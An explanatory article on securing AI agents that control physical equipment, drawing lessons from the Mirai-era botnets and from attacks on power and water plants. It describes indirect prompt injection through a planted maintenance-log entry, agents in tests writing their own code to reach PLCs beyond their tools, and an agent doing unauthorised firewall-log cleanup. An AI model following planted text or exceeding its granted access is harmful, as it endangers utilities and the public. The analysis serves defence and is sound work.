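# AI agents that control physical equipment, and what attacks on insecure networked devices teach about securing them

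## How sensors, controllers and AI agents act on physical systems

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or change a physical process, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Examples include water pump controllers and the systems that open substation breakers or regulate an office block's heating. Homes and factories also contain Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are objects such as cameras and meters that have a computer and a network connection. For two decades attackers have broken into both kinds of equipment, often through weak passwords, open connections and networks with no internal barriers.

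Engineers are now connecting AI agents to the same equipment. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human involvement in between. Inductive Automation (2025) has previewed a module that links AI systems to Ignition, its industrial automation platform. Research groups have used language models to control simulated factories and, in one case, a working spray-coating machine. Agents like these have actuation rights, which are permissions to issue commands that change something physical.

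### One control loop

A hypothetical water tank can hold 600 m³ and currently holds 420 m³. A fill pump adds 120 m³/h while it runs, the town draws a steady 40 m³/h, and a sensor measures the level.

The parts that keep such a tank at the right level are much the same as those in a refinery or a bottling plant. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures the property again.

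The tank's controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs fixed logic to control equipment such as pumps and valves. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle, called a scan, in which the PLC reads sensor values, evaluates its logic using stored state and the operators' settings, and sends new commands. The tank's logic could be two lines long, with one line to start the pump when the level drops below a low mark and another to stop it when the level passes a high mark. Engineers call this a closed loop because the pump's work changes the next reading. A timer that ran the pump from midnight to four, whatever the level, would be an open loop.

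Loops can also be nested, with one supplying the set point for another. For example, a slow supervisory loop can set the level the tank should reach by morning, while a faster loop brings the tank to that level. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. AI agents usually operate in the slower loops.

Dangerous processes, such as those in chemical plants and refineries, often have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and equipment used only to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary controls, though some newer products let the two communicate. A water tank might have only an interlock, which is a fixed rule that blocks or reverses an unsafe action and is enforced outside the system it limits. For example, a float switch can cut power to the pump when the water gets too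 high.

Much of this equipment is old and has weak security. NIST notes that many OT devices lack encryption, error logging or even passwords, and installing an update can require an outage planned days or weeks ahead. Defenders have therefore focused mostly on securing what surrounds the devices.

### The Purdue levels

People in the field use the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s, to describe where a device sits and what surrounds it. The model sorts a company's systems into six levels, from equipment in direct contact with the physical process up to corporate computing.

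| Level | What it holds | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enterprise networks | The utility's corporate data centre |
| 4 | Business networks at a site | Office computers, email, the maintenance log |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | A server that records levels from every tank |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's screen for this tank |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor and the pump |

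*The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the SANS security training institute, points out that the model was meant to describe how control systems and business networks should relate, not to secure them. Defenders kept it because it shows where barriers can go, and because of a pattern SANS draws from it, that devices at lower levels have more power over the process and less ability to defend themselves. Companies once left levels 3 and 4 unconnected, with an "air gap" between them, but this is now rare because billing and planning departments want plant data.

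*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine security agencies from seven countries, places predictive machine learning, such as a model that detects a failing bearing, mostly at levels 0 to 3. The guide, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places large language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent that schedules pumping does not fit either group, because its model may run in an office network or a cloud service while its commands end up at level 1.

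### One agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, outside data sources, memory and some way of planning, and by giving the system permissions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national security agencies wrote together.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind, built for a simulated factory with six stations around a conveyor belt. The agents run in a typical loop. Software first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input on that turn. It includes standing instructions, production orders, the factory's current state and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for the software to do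 something, such as move a plate one step along the belt. The software executes the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text without a tool call.

The model therefore never controls the belt directly. A separate program, which Zhou and colleagues call the runner, validates each request, executes it and returns the result. That program is a natural place for checks. Köhle and colleagues added a check just before the model's turn, using a component that removes from the tool list any operation that is physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that no one has loaded.

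A fair reason to use an AI agent is that a conventional scheduler copes only with faults its programmers foresaw. Some faults are also silent, meaning that a machine reports success although nothing has moved. In one test, a stretch of conveyor failed in this way. An arrangement with one coordinating agent routed plates around the blockage in all ten runs, though nobody had written fault-handling code. Two other arrangements, one with a single agent and one in which the stations' agents messaged each other directly, did better across the nine challenges overall, solving 93% on average. All of these tests took place in simulation.

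### Where the two loops join

The AI agent's loop connects to the controller's loop through a value in the PLC's memory. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a physical Siemens PLC with four adjustable parameters. They used OPC UA, an industrial communication standard that gives each variable in a controller an address, and gave the model three tools: one reads a variable, one overwrites it, and one adjusts it by an amount or a percentage. An operator types a command, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and a short program connects to the PLC and makes the change. The program returns the result to the model, which reports to the operator or calls another tool.

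Five models each received 50 commands and together got 235 of the 250 right. Nine of the errors came from a lost minus sign, so that "Reduce speed by 10" raised the speed by 10. In another case, a model asked to increase the speed by 20 made the change twice. One response counted as an error was a model asking for confirmation before acting, which an operator might well prefer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But the wrong commands were as well formed as the right ones, and the PLC carried them out. The group then applied the design to the spray-coating machine, where writing a phrase into a single variable starts a robot arm on a complete coating run.

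Agents are too slow to replace the programmable logic controller (PLC). *What is model context protocol?*, a trade-press article in Control Design about a common standard for connecting models to tools, reports that the translation layer alone takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the machine's own control loop takes under 10. The model's processing time adds to that delay. The article also says that an agent cannot bypass this layer to reach the hardware, but this is true only if the network provides no other path. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had network access and ordinary programming tools, and they wrote their own code to communicate with PLCs directly.

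Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the research, argue that the model should act as a slow supervisor over a fast controller, and they give the arrangement a mathematical form. For a single process it reduces to

u(t) = κ(x(t); θₖ), from the model's k-th call until its next one.

Here x is the measured state, u is the command to the equipment, κ is the fast control law, and θₖ is the settings from the model's k-th call. For the tank, x is the level, u turns the pump on or off, and θₖ could be the low and high marks. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the last settings.

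The model's choice may differ from the ideal one by an error δ. Du and Chan assume that large values of δ are improbable and that a small error in the settings causes only a proportionately small error in the command. A well-designed fast loop can then absorb the error much as it absorbs a gust of wind or a noisy sensor. They present this as a design template, not a theorem. An on/off pump doesn't fit the second assumption well, since a slight change in a setting can switch it from off to on. The assumption that large errors are improbable is a bigger problem. It suits a model that makes occasional random mistakes, but an outsider who can write some of what the model reads can deliberately steer it toward a large error.

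Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the most similar published system to the tank example in *WaterAdmin*. Their language model reads descriptions of community events and predicts how much water each zone will need. The design also lets it set pressure ranges and tank levels. A separate optimizer, trained on a hydraulic simulator, sets pump speeds and valves. They did not let the language model control the pumps directly because it is slow and may propose physically impossible actions. On a simulated network with three tanks, the best version used 71% less energy than the optimizer alone. However, it let pressure fall below the permitted minimum at a rate of about 15%, so the results hardly justify connecting it to a town's water system.

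The tank's agent schedules pumping. It has tools to read the tank's level, read the maintenance log and set when the PLC runs the pump. Technicians and contractors type the log entries as free text.

The agent differs most from the PLC in reading that log. Given the same readings and stored state, a PLC computes the same output every time, whereas a language model can give different answers to identical prompts. That difference matters for testing, but the kind of input matters more for security. The PLC receives a number. A false number can mislead it, and a sensor stuck at 200 m³ would keep the pump running, but no number can make it disregard the high mark, whereas text can make a model do so. Suppose a log entry says the sensor has been reading high since Tuesday's repair. A good agent should take the entry into account if a technician wrote it, which is much of the reason for having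 an agent, but it may also do so if somebody else wrote it.

A sensible reading of the text doesn't guarantee a safe result either. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey mainly about robots and vehicles, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. For example, starting the pump is fine at 420 m³ but causes a spill at 599 m³.

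### The defences, and the attack that tests them

Authentication is checking that a person, device or program is who or what it claims to be, for example with a password or cryptographic key. In the design Hofmann and colleagues used, the model's instructions contain the credentials for the machine, so the model connects to the PLC as a properly identified client whatever led it to act.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, an agent that only forecasts demand doesn't need permission to start a pump.

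Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts what may pass between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that let only neighbouring levels of the Purdue model connect, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0.

Prompt injection is text written so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in data, such as a log entry, rather than from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The phrase refers to an older idea in security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

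### Three situations that people run together

Most headlines about AI and industrial security concern attackers who use AI against devices, a threat that utilities face even if they have no AI agents of their own. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, and went from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, covered a report that Anthropic's Claude could help attackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, on commercial PLCs wired to simulated processes, 75 of 240 attempts produced a lasting physical effect.

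An agent may also work exactly as its designers intended but act on false data from a compromised device. If an attacker makes the tank's sensor report 200 m³, the agent will probably schedule too much pumping, as the PLC's fixed logic would. The agent might do better than the PLC, because it can check whether the reading matches the hours the pump has already run. Köhle and colleagues saw their agents diagnose faults from such mismatches. But an agent reads more sources than a PLC does, and an attacker can falsify each of them.

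The agent itself can also be the weak component. Even if every sensor is accurate and every password is strong, the agent can do the wrong thing because it makes an error, like the lost minus sign, or because someone persuades it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an office example. A company lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

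A single incident can involve both a compromised device and a persuadable agent. A false entry planted in the maintenance log, for example, does damage because the agent follows it. Ma and colleagues argue that many failures of AI in physical systems arise from the interaction between the language model and the control system, rather than from either alone. Connecting an agent creates this part of the problem, and attackers who use AI make it worse because they can reach more sensors and logs with less skill.

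The six agencies behind the Australian-led guidance advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Filling a town's water tank is hard to describe that way, but some organisations will still want to use an agent for it. Most of the defences developed in response to attacks on insecure devices block commands from people who aren't authorised to give them. An agent that fills the tank is authorised, so some of these defences may not work if an attacker uses text to persuade it to misuse its access.

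## What botnets of insecure devices taught

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory-set passwords. It formed them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an operator controls without their owners' knowledge. Mirai's operators used the devices only to send internet traffic, whereas some attackers on power, water and industrial plants have controlled physical processes. Mirai is relevant to AI agents because a very large number of devices had the same weakness, as agents that share a model may, and because fixing the devices proved much harder than breaking into them.

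### Mirai

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the outbreak from seven months of records. They relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where they could watch for machines scanning the internet at random. More than 55 million addresses sent scans with Mirai's distinctive pattern, but home connections change address often, so the group counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour.

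By that count, Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes on 1 August 2016, and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices settled between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017. Most of the devices the group could identify were routers, cameras and digital video recorders, but it could determine the type or maker for only about a third of the records it examined.

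Mirai's method of infection was crude. Each infected device tried internet addresses at random, looking for machines that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old protocol. When one answered, Mirai tried ten logins drawn at random from a list of 62. If a device accepted only one login on the list, each round of ten had about a one in six chance of success. Mirai still spread because so many infected devices were scanning.

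Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to a target at once so that it can no longer serve its real users. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 of these attacks in five months. An earlier attack, on 21 September 2016, hit the journalist Brian Krebs's website, Krebs on Security, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average for attacks on that site. If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part, each had to send only two or three megabits per second, about as much as one video stream.

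A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that translates website names into internet addresses, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other sites. The attackers were probably targeting gaming networks, since several of the Dyn addresses they attacked served Sony's PlayStation. The other sites seem to have been affected only because they also used Dyn.

### The record up to 2026

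Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, and rival operators soon ran their own versions. Its descendants are still in use. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices in the year to August 2026. Mirai accounted for 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs. The percentage is based on versions of the software, not infected devices, and comes from one company's customers, but it suggests that attackers have had little reason to write new malware from scratch.

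Aisuru is the best-known recent botnet, but outsiders don't know its size very well. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for websites, estimated in 2025 that it had one to four million infected machines. Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, reports a lower figure from the network operator Arelion, more than 500,000. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists cloud machines alongside the routers and cameras, so the botnet includes more than cheap devices. In November 2025, Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, roughly 50 times the size of the one on Krebs's site. It lasted 35 seconds, according to Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*.

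In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the botnets' operators had hijacked more than three million devices in total and sold access to other criminals. Court documents allege that Aisuru issued over 200,000 attack commands.

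The operation's effect is unclear. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. It suggests the March operation as a possible reason, but the timing doesn't fit well. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves 130 for the first quarter, so they increased sixfold in the three months after the operation. Attackers had also moved toward reflection, in which they use ordinary servers to flood the victim. One form of reflection surged in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third, so some of the rise and fall may have little to do with hijacked devices.

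Two of the newest cases broke assumptions behind the defences of 2016. In one, Kimwolf infected devices that home routers normally shield from the internet. Krebs (2026) explains in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that many Android TV boxes carry software for "residential proxy" services, which rent out a household's connection to strangers. A flaw in those services let attackers use one box to reach other devices on the same home network.

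The other case is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026. No one had to break into the boxes, so strong passwords would not have protected the buyers. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built and ran the botnet itself for profit. As Krebs describes it, the malware loaded when the buyer first switched the box on. It rented out the buyer's internet connection and committed advertising fraud.

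### Why the weakness lasted

Factory passwords were a known problem before Mirai. An earlier botnet, Carna, had used them to take control of 420,000 devices. Manufacturers kept shipping devices with factory passwords because using one password for a whole product line is cheap, since every unit gets identical software and every manual the same instructions. But anyone who learns one camera's password also has the password for every other camera that still uses it.

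A bad password is less dangerous on a device that strangers cannot reach. Many of these devices accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, usually without their owners asking for it. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended that makers ship devices closed to remote connections, or limit remote access to the local network or named providers.

Updates were the third problem. Restarting an infected device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could be infected again. Many devices had no practical way to receive a fix. A camera has no screen to display a warning, and the maker often doesn't know who owns it. Support also ends long before the hardware fails. Pogorelec notes that the attacks Zscaler blocked included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

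These weaknesses are all fixable, and desktop computing vendors had largely fixed them. They persisted in cheap devices mainly for economic reasons. A hijacked camera still works, so its owner has little reason to act, and the maker has already been paid. The cost falls on the operators of the websites that the attacks take offline. On the day of the attack on Krebs's site, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Competition between camera makers does not remove it, because a buyer comparing two cameras sees their prices but not their password policies.

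In late November 2016, a version of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in how internet providers remotely manage home routers, and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The company quickly patched its customers' routers with an automatic update system, which used the same remote channel through which the infection had spread. Other European networks that had suddenly become some of the most heavily infected had also dropped back by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom had a reason to act because its customers had lost their connections, and it could act without asking each of them to do anything.

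### The laws that followed

Legislators and standards bodies went after the password first, then the update.

| Rule | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB-327 | In force January 2020 | "Reasonable" security features; for devices with remote login, a password unique to each unit or one the user must set before first use |
| ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices | Published June 2020; voluntary by itself | No universal default passwords; a way to report flaws; software kept up to date |
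| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime | In force April 2024 | No universal default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published minimum period for security updates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force December 2024; reporting duties from September 2026; main duties from December 2027 | Secure default settings; handling of flaws through a support period, normally at least five years |

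The British regime requires sellers to state how long updates will last but sets no minimum, so a manufacturer can comply by promising a very short period. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It already requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products they sold earlier. Its main design requirements will apply only to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027 and to older products that their makers substantially change.

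There is little public evidence that these rules changed the devices on sale. Botnet figures cannot provide it because they mix new devices with old ones and cover countries where none of the rules apply. For example, IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet that still spreads partly through weak Telnet passwords, but the roughly 2,000 active machines it counted were in mainland China.

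The kinds of attack are weak evidence of progress. Command injection, which exploits a software flaw to make a device run the attacker's commands, was the most common technique in Zscaler's data, ahead of password guessing. That would be expected if default passwords were dying out, but Antonakakis and colleagues predicted it in 2017, before any of these laws existed, and Mirai's operators had begun to exploit software flaws by November 2016. A better test would be to buy the same kinds of camera and router from the same shops every year and check them. The password rules at least suit this test, since an inspector can check whether two new cameras share a login.

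### The same causes in AI agents

**Shared weaknesses.** A company that connects an agent to its equipment normally gets its own access key from the model's supplier, so there may be no factory password to steal. But a few companies supply the models for a large share of agents, so many agents run on the same model. If one copy of a model follows a planted instruction, the same wording may well work on other copies.

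The comparison is loose, because a password works every time on every device that has it, while a model's response depends on its instructions, its tools and whatever else it is reading. But Mirai shows that an attack doesn't have to be reliable. If a planted sentence worked on one agent in 50, someone attacking a single water tank would probably fail, but someone who could place the sentence in front of 10,000 agents would expect to succeed with 200 of them.

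**Exposure.** Agents have an advantage here, because an attacker has to place malicious text where the agent will read it. Mirai could try to connect to any address on the internet, but an outsider who wants to reach the tank's agent must first get an entry into the maintenance log. That may be easy if contractors submit entries by email or a web form. If only four technicians with their own accounts can write to the log, the attacker's job is much harder than any Mirai operator's was. A developer can also expose an agent more directly, by leaving the server that holds its tools open to the internet, as Mirai's targets were.

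Kimwolf is a reason not to rely on the firewall to protect a PLC. The TV box sat inside the home network, accepted traffic from outside and passed it to other devices on that network. An agent that reads outside text and can write to a PLC is in a similar position, even if nobody can connect to the PLC directly.

Agents differ most from cameras in how they are updated. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, without finding the owners or persuading them to install anything. If researchers find a wording that makes the model misuse its tools, the supplier can retrain the model or filter the wording within days, perhaps hours. No camera maker could do anything like that in 2016, and Deutsche Telekom came closest.

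There are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. A default password is a single defect that can be fixed completely, but models have a general tendency to follow planted text, so blocking one wording leaves others. The supplier also controls only the model. The utility or its contractor usually controls the program that executes tool calls, the credentials for the PLC and the list of things the agent may do, and those become outdated like any other industrial software. A utility that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own server has to install a corrected version itself, and it may put that off for years, as plants do with other updates.

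Letting a supplier update models centrally creates a risk for physical equipment. An engineer who has tested the tank's agent for a month has tested only one version of the model. If the supplier changes it overnight, to fix a security flaw or for another reason, the agent may start to schedule pumping differently. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, which keeps the test results valid but delays the fix. They also retire old versions, so while a camera's owner may be left with a device that is no longer supported, the agent's owner may have to move to an untested model on a date someone else has chosen. XCPE is the extreme case of trusting whoever controls the software remotely. Nothing suggests that the major model suppliers would behave like Videostrong, but an intruder inside a supplier's systems would have the same reach.

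The analogy with Mirai is weakest on who bears the cost of an attack, and the difference favors agents. If an agent overfills a town's water tank, the utility loses water, repairs the damage and answers to the town. It therefore has an incentive, which the owners of hijacked cameras lacked, to buy a secure product. Part of the cost still falls on the families whose basements flood, and a contract may leave the model's supplier and the company that built the agent paying little or nothing. If attackers used the agent only to reach other targets, the utility would also have little incentive to buy a secure product, since it might see the tank filling normally for months.

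The device laws cover agents unevenly. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software as well as hardware, so it will cover some agent products sold in Europe, but it mostly excludes services that run purely online. The rule that each device must have its own password also has no obvious equivalent for agents. An inspector can check a camera's password, but no supplier could show that it complied with a law requiring its model never to obey instructions planted in the text it reads.

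### Whether agents are repeating the pattern

Some security writers think the industry is again installing products before securing them. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that let attackers slip commands into website databases and led to many data breaches, and fears a similar wave as companies add language models to existing products without designing for prompt injection. The history of connected devices supports the general worry. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute the Mirai botnet mainly to device makers ignoring practices that the makers of desktop systems adopted after the computer worms of the 2000s. The device makers were a new group of companies selling a new kind of product, and they had not had to learn those practices.

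The warnings have arguably come earlier this time. California passed its law two years after Mirai, when the cameras were already installed. National security agencies published guidance on AI in industrial systems in 2025, while most publicly described agents of this kind were still running in simulators and laboratories. That difference is real, but early warnings did not protect the cameras. Researchers had been describing the flaws of connected devices for years before 2016, and Carna had demonstrated the central one on hundreds of thousands of them.

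A stronger reason for optimism is that a few suppliers can act for everyone. Intermediaries such as network operators and proxy services, rather than device owners, made some of the most effective repairs in the botnet record. Deutsche Telekom made one of them. Krebs reports that in 2026, dozens of proxy services fixed the flaw that Kimwolf had used, which broke the botnet into much smaller pieces without anyone having to update millions of TV boxes. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the operator intervened. Model suppliers are in a comparable position, and unlike the camera makers, they have customers who keep paying and can leave.

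On balance, the record suggests that agents share only some of the risks of insecure cameras. A flaw in a widely used model could reach many sites at once, but the supplier could probably reduce it faster than anyone ever repaired a botnet's devices. Sites would still be at risk in the days before the supplier did so, and from flaws in the parts of each agent that it doesn't control. Anyone connecting an agent to equipment should therefore know beforehand who can change the model, how much notice they will give, and how to run the equipment without the agent. That is easy for the tank, because its PLC can keep filling it once staff have checked the last marks the agent set.

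## What attacks on power, water and industrial plants taught

Some attackers, unlike Mirai's operators, have used industrial equipment to open breakers and valves, stop pumps and wreck centrifuges. Investigators have described enough of these attacks to compare them by how the attacker gained access, what authority that access gave, what happened physically, and what limited the harm.

The same points apply to an AI agent. An outsider gains access to the tank's agent by getting text into the maintenance log, and the agent's tools determine how much authority that access gives. The physical result depends on how full the tank is and on whether anything besides the agent can stop the pump.

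### The cases side by side

| Case | Access | Authority | Physical result | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000 | Radio link, used by a former contractor's employee | Commands to sewage pumping stations | 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | Staff traced the faults; police found the equipment |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Probably infected removable drives | Control of the centrifuges' PLCs | Damage to perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Staff replaced machines; the code ignored other plants |
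| Ukraine, 2015 | Malicious emails, then stolen logins | The operators' own control screens | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Earlier break-in to the grid company's network | Automated breaker commands | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Manual switching; an attackers' error |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Office network, then an engineering computer | Reprogramming of safety controllers | Two emergency shutdowns | The controllers' internal checks |
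| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 (disputed) | Remote-access software, by the first account | An operator's screen | A chemical setting changed briefly | The operator changed it back |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | Internet-facing PLC with a factory password or none | Full reprogramming | Pumping stopped at one station | Manual operation |
| Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | Internet-facing control panel with a weak password | Control of a dam valve | Valve fully open for four hours | The riverbed could carry far more water |
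| Polish wind and solar sites, December 2025 | Remote login without a second factor | Administrator rights | Remote control lost at 30 or more sites | Generation continued without the damaged devices |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A wind farm's cellular router, then a factory password | Stopping and locking PLCs | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Operators reloaded backups |
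| US water utilities, July 2026 | Internet-facing PLCs | Changing settings and passwords | Some pressure loss and flooding | Manual operation |

### Valid access in the wrong hands

Early in 2000, a man made sewage pumps fail in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, by sending radio commands to the pumping stations. He had worked for the company that installed their control system, and the local council had turned him down for a job. The faults had no obvious cause at first. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of operational technology, dates them from late January to 23 April and notes that the control system was new.

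According to an archived 2001 report from Information Security News, the attacker made at least 46 attempts to take control of the Maroochy sewage system. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, reports that sewage reached parks, rivers and a hotel. At one point the attacker also locked an investigator out of the network. Queensland Judgments (2002) records that a court found him guilty of 26 counts of using a restricted computer without consent, among other offences, and sentenced him to two years in prison.

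In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss call this a targeted attack by a knowledgeable person. He had the right radio equipment and software and knew how the pumps worked, so he had few defenses left to get past.

The attackers in Ukraine in December 2015 started as outsiders but gained insiders' access by stealing staff logins at three regional electricity companies. They took over the control screens, and some operators watched the attackers move their cursors and open breakers. A year later, malware at a transmission substation near Kyiv sent commands to breakers without anyone at a screen, using the ordinary protocols of grid equipment. Engineers designed those protocols when only a control centre could reach the equipment, and the breakers could not check who had sent a command.

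In most of the cases, the equipment worked as designed. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder switched PLCs into stop mode, which is meant for maintenance, and then used their password protection to lock the owners out. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down as a result, according to the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team. The attackers in the American cases of 2023 and 2026 also used passwords to lock owners out of their controllers.

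This part of the record applies most directly to AI agents. An attacker who persuades the tank's agent doesn't need to steal a login, because the agent already has one. But an intruder at a Ukrainian control screen could use every function on it, whereas the agent can use only the functions its tools provide. A utility can limit the agent to a few functions, but a human operator may need any function on the screen in an emergency.

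### Weak passwords

Many recent attackers needed little skill to get in. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began breaking into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The devices were reachable from the internet and still had their factory passwords or had none. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024) counts at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in American water systems. The attackers replaced the control programs with ones that did nothing and put a political message on the screens.

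One of the devices belonged to the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the attack idled pumps at a remote station that regulates pressure for two nearby towns, and that crews switched to a manual backup. CISA said in an alert the same week, *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), that there was no known risk to the drinking water. In the message on the screens, the attackers declared all Israeli-made equipment a target, so they seem to have chosen the station for the brand of its controller and may not have known what the station pumped.

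In April 2025 someone opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, western Norway, through a control panel with a weak password. For four hours, the valve released about 500 litres per second more than the required flow, roughly 7,200 m³ in total, or enough to fill the example tank twelve times. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres per second, and the extra water did no damage. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

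The attack on Polish wind and solar sites was much better organised, though it relied on similar weaknesses. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found that every affected site had a remote-access gateway that accepted internet logins without a second check, such as a code from a phone. Many of the devices behind the gateways still had factory logins. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, the attackers used these logins to disable controllers and communication equipment. The grid company lost remote control of at least 30 sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

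The Polish sites also offer some of the best field evidence that changing a default password works. The attackers got into and damaged the computers that displayed a site's status if those computers still had the installer's default password. Where someone had set a different password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. The same attackers hit these sites on the same day, though the sites weren't matched as they would be in an experiment.

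The attackers logged in even to a cellular router whose installer had replaced the factory password, and CERT Polska could not determine how. Many sites had segmented their networks into zones, but the attackers had administrator rights on the gateway that enforced the divisions, so they could move between zones freely.

A utility can fix most of this before it connects an agent, without any knowledge of AI. The agent is an extra reason to do so, because a PLC with a factory password is open to any program that can reach it, including an agent that has general network access and bypasses the tools its designers gave it.

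### Preparation and process knowledge

Getting into a controller is easier than knowing what to do there. The clearest case of attackers who knew what to do is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, on a network with no internet connection, and probably arrived on removable drives. The security company Symantec found that the code did nothing to a controller unless the controller was running particular makes of motor drive at unusually high speeds. It then changed the speeds enough to strain the machines. Part of the code also recorded normal sensor readings and played them back during an attack, so that neither the operators nor the safety logic detected a problem.

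Writing Stuxnet required the target plant's equipment list, a good understanding of centrifuges and very likely a test installation. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet damaged an estimated 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, a figure based on international inspectors' counts of installed machines.

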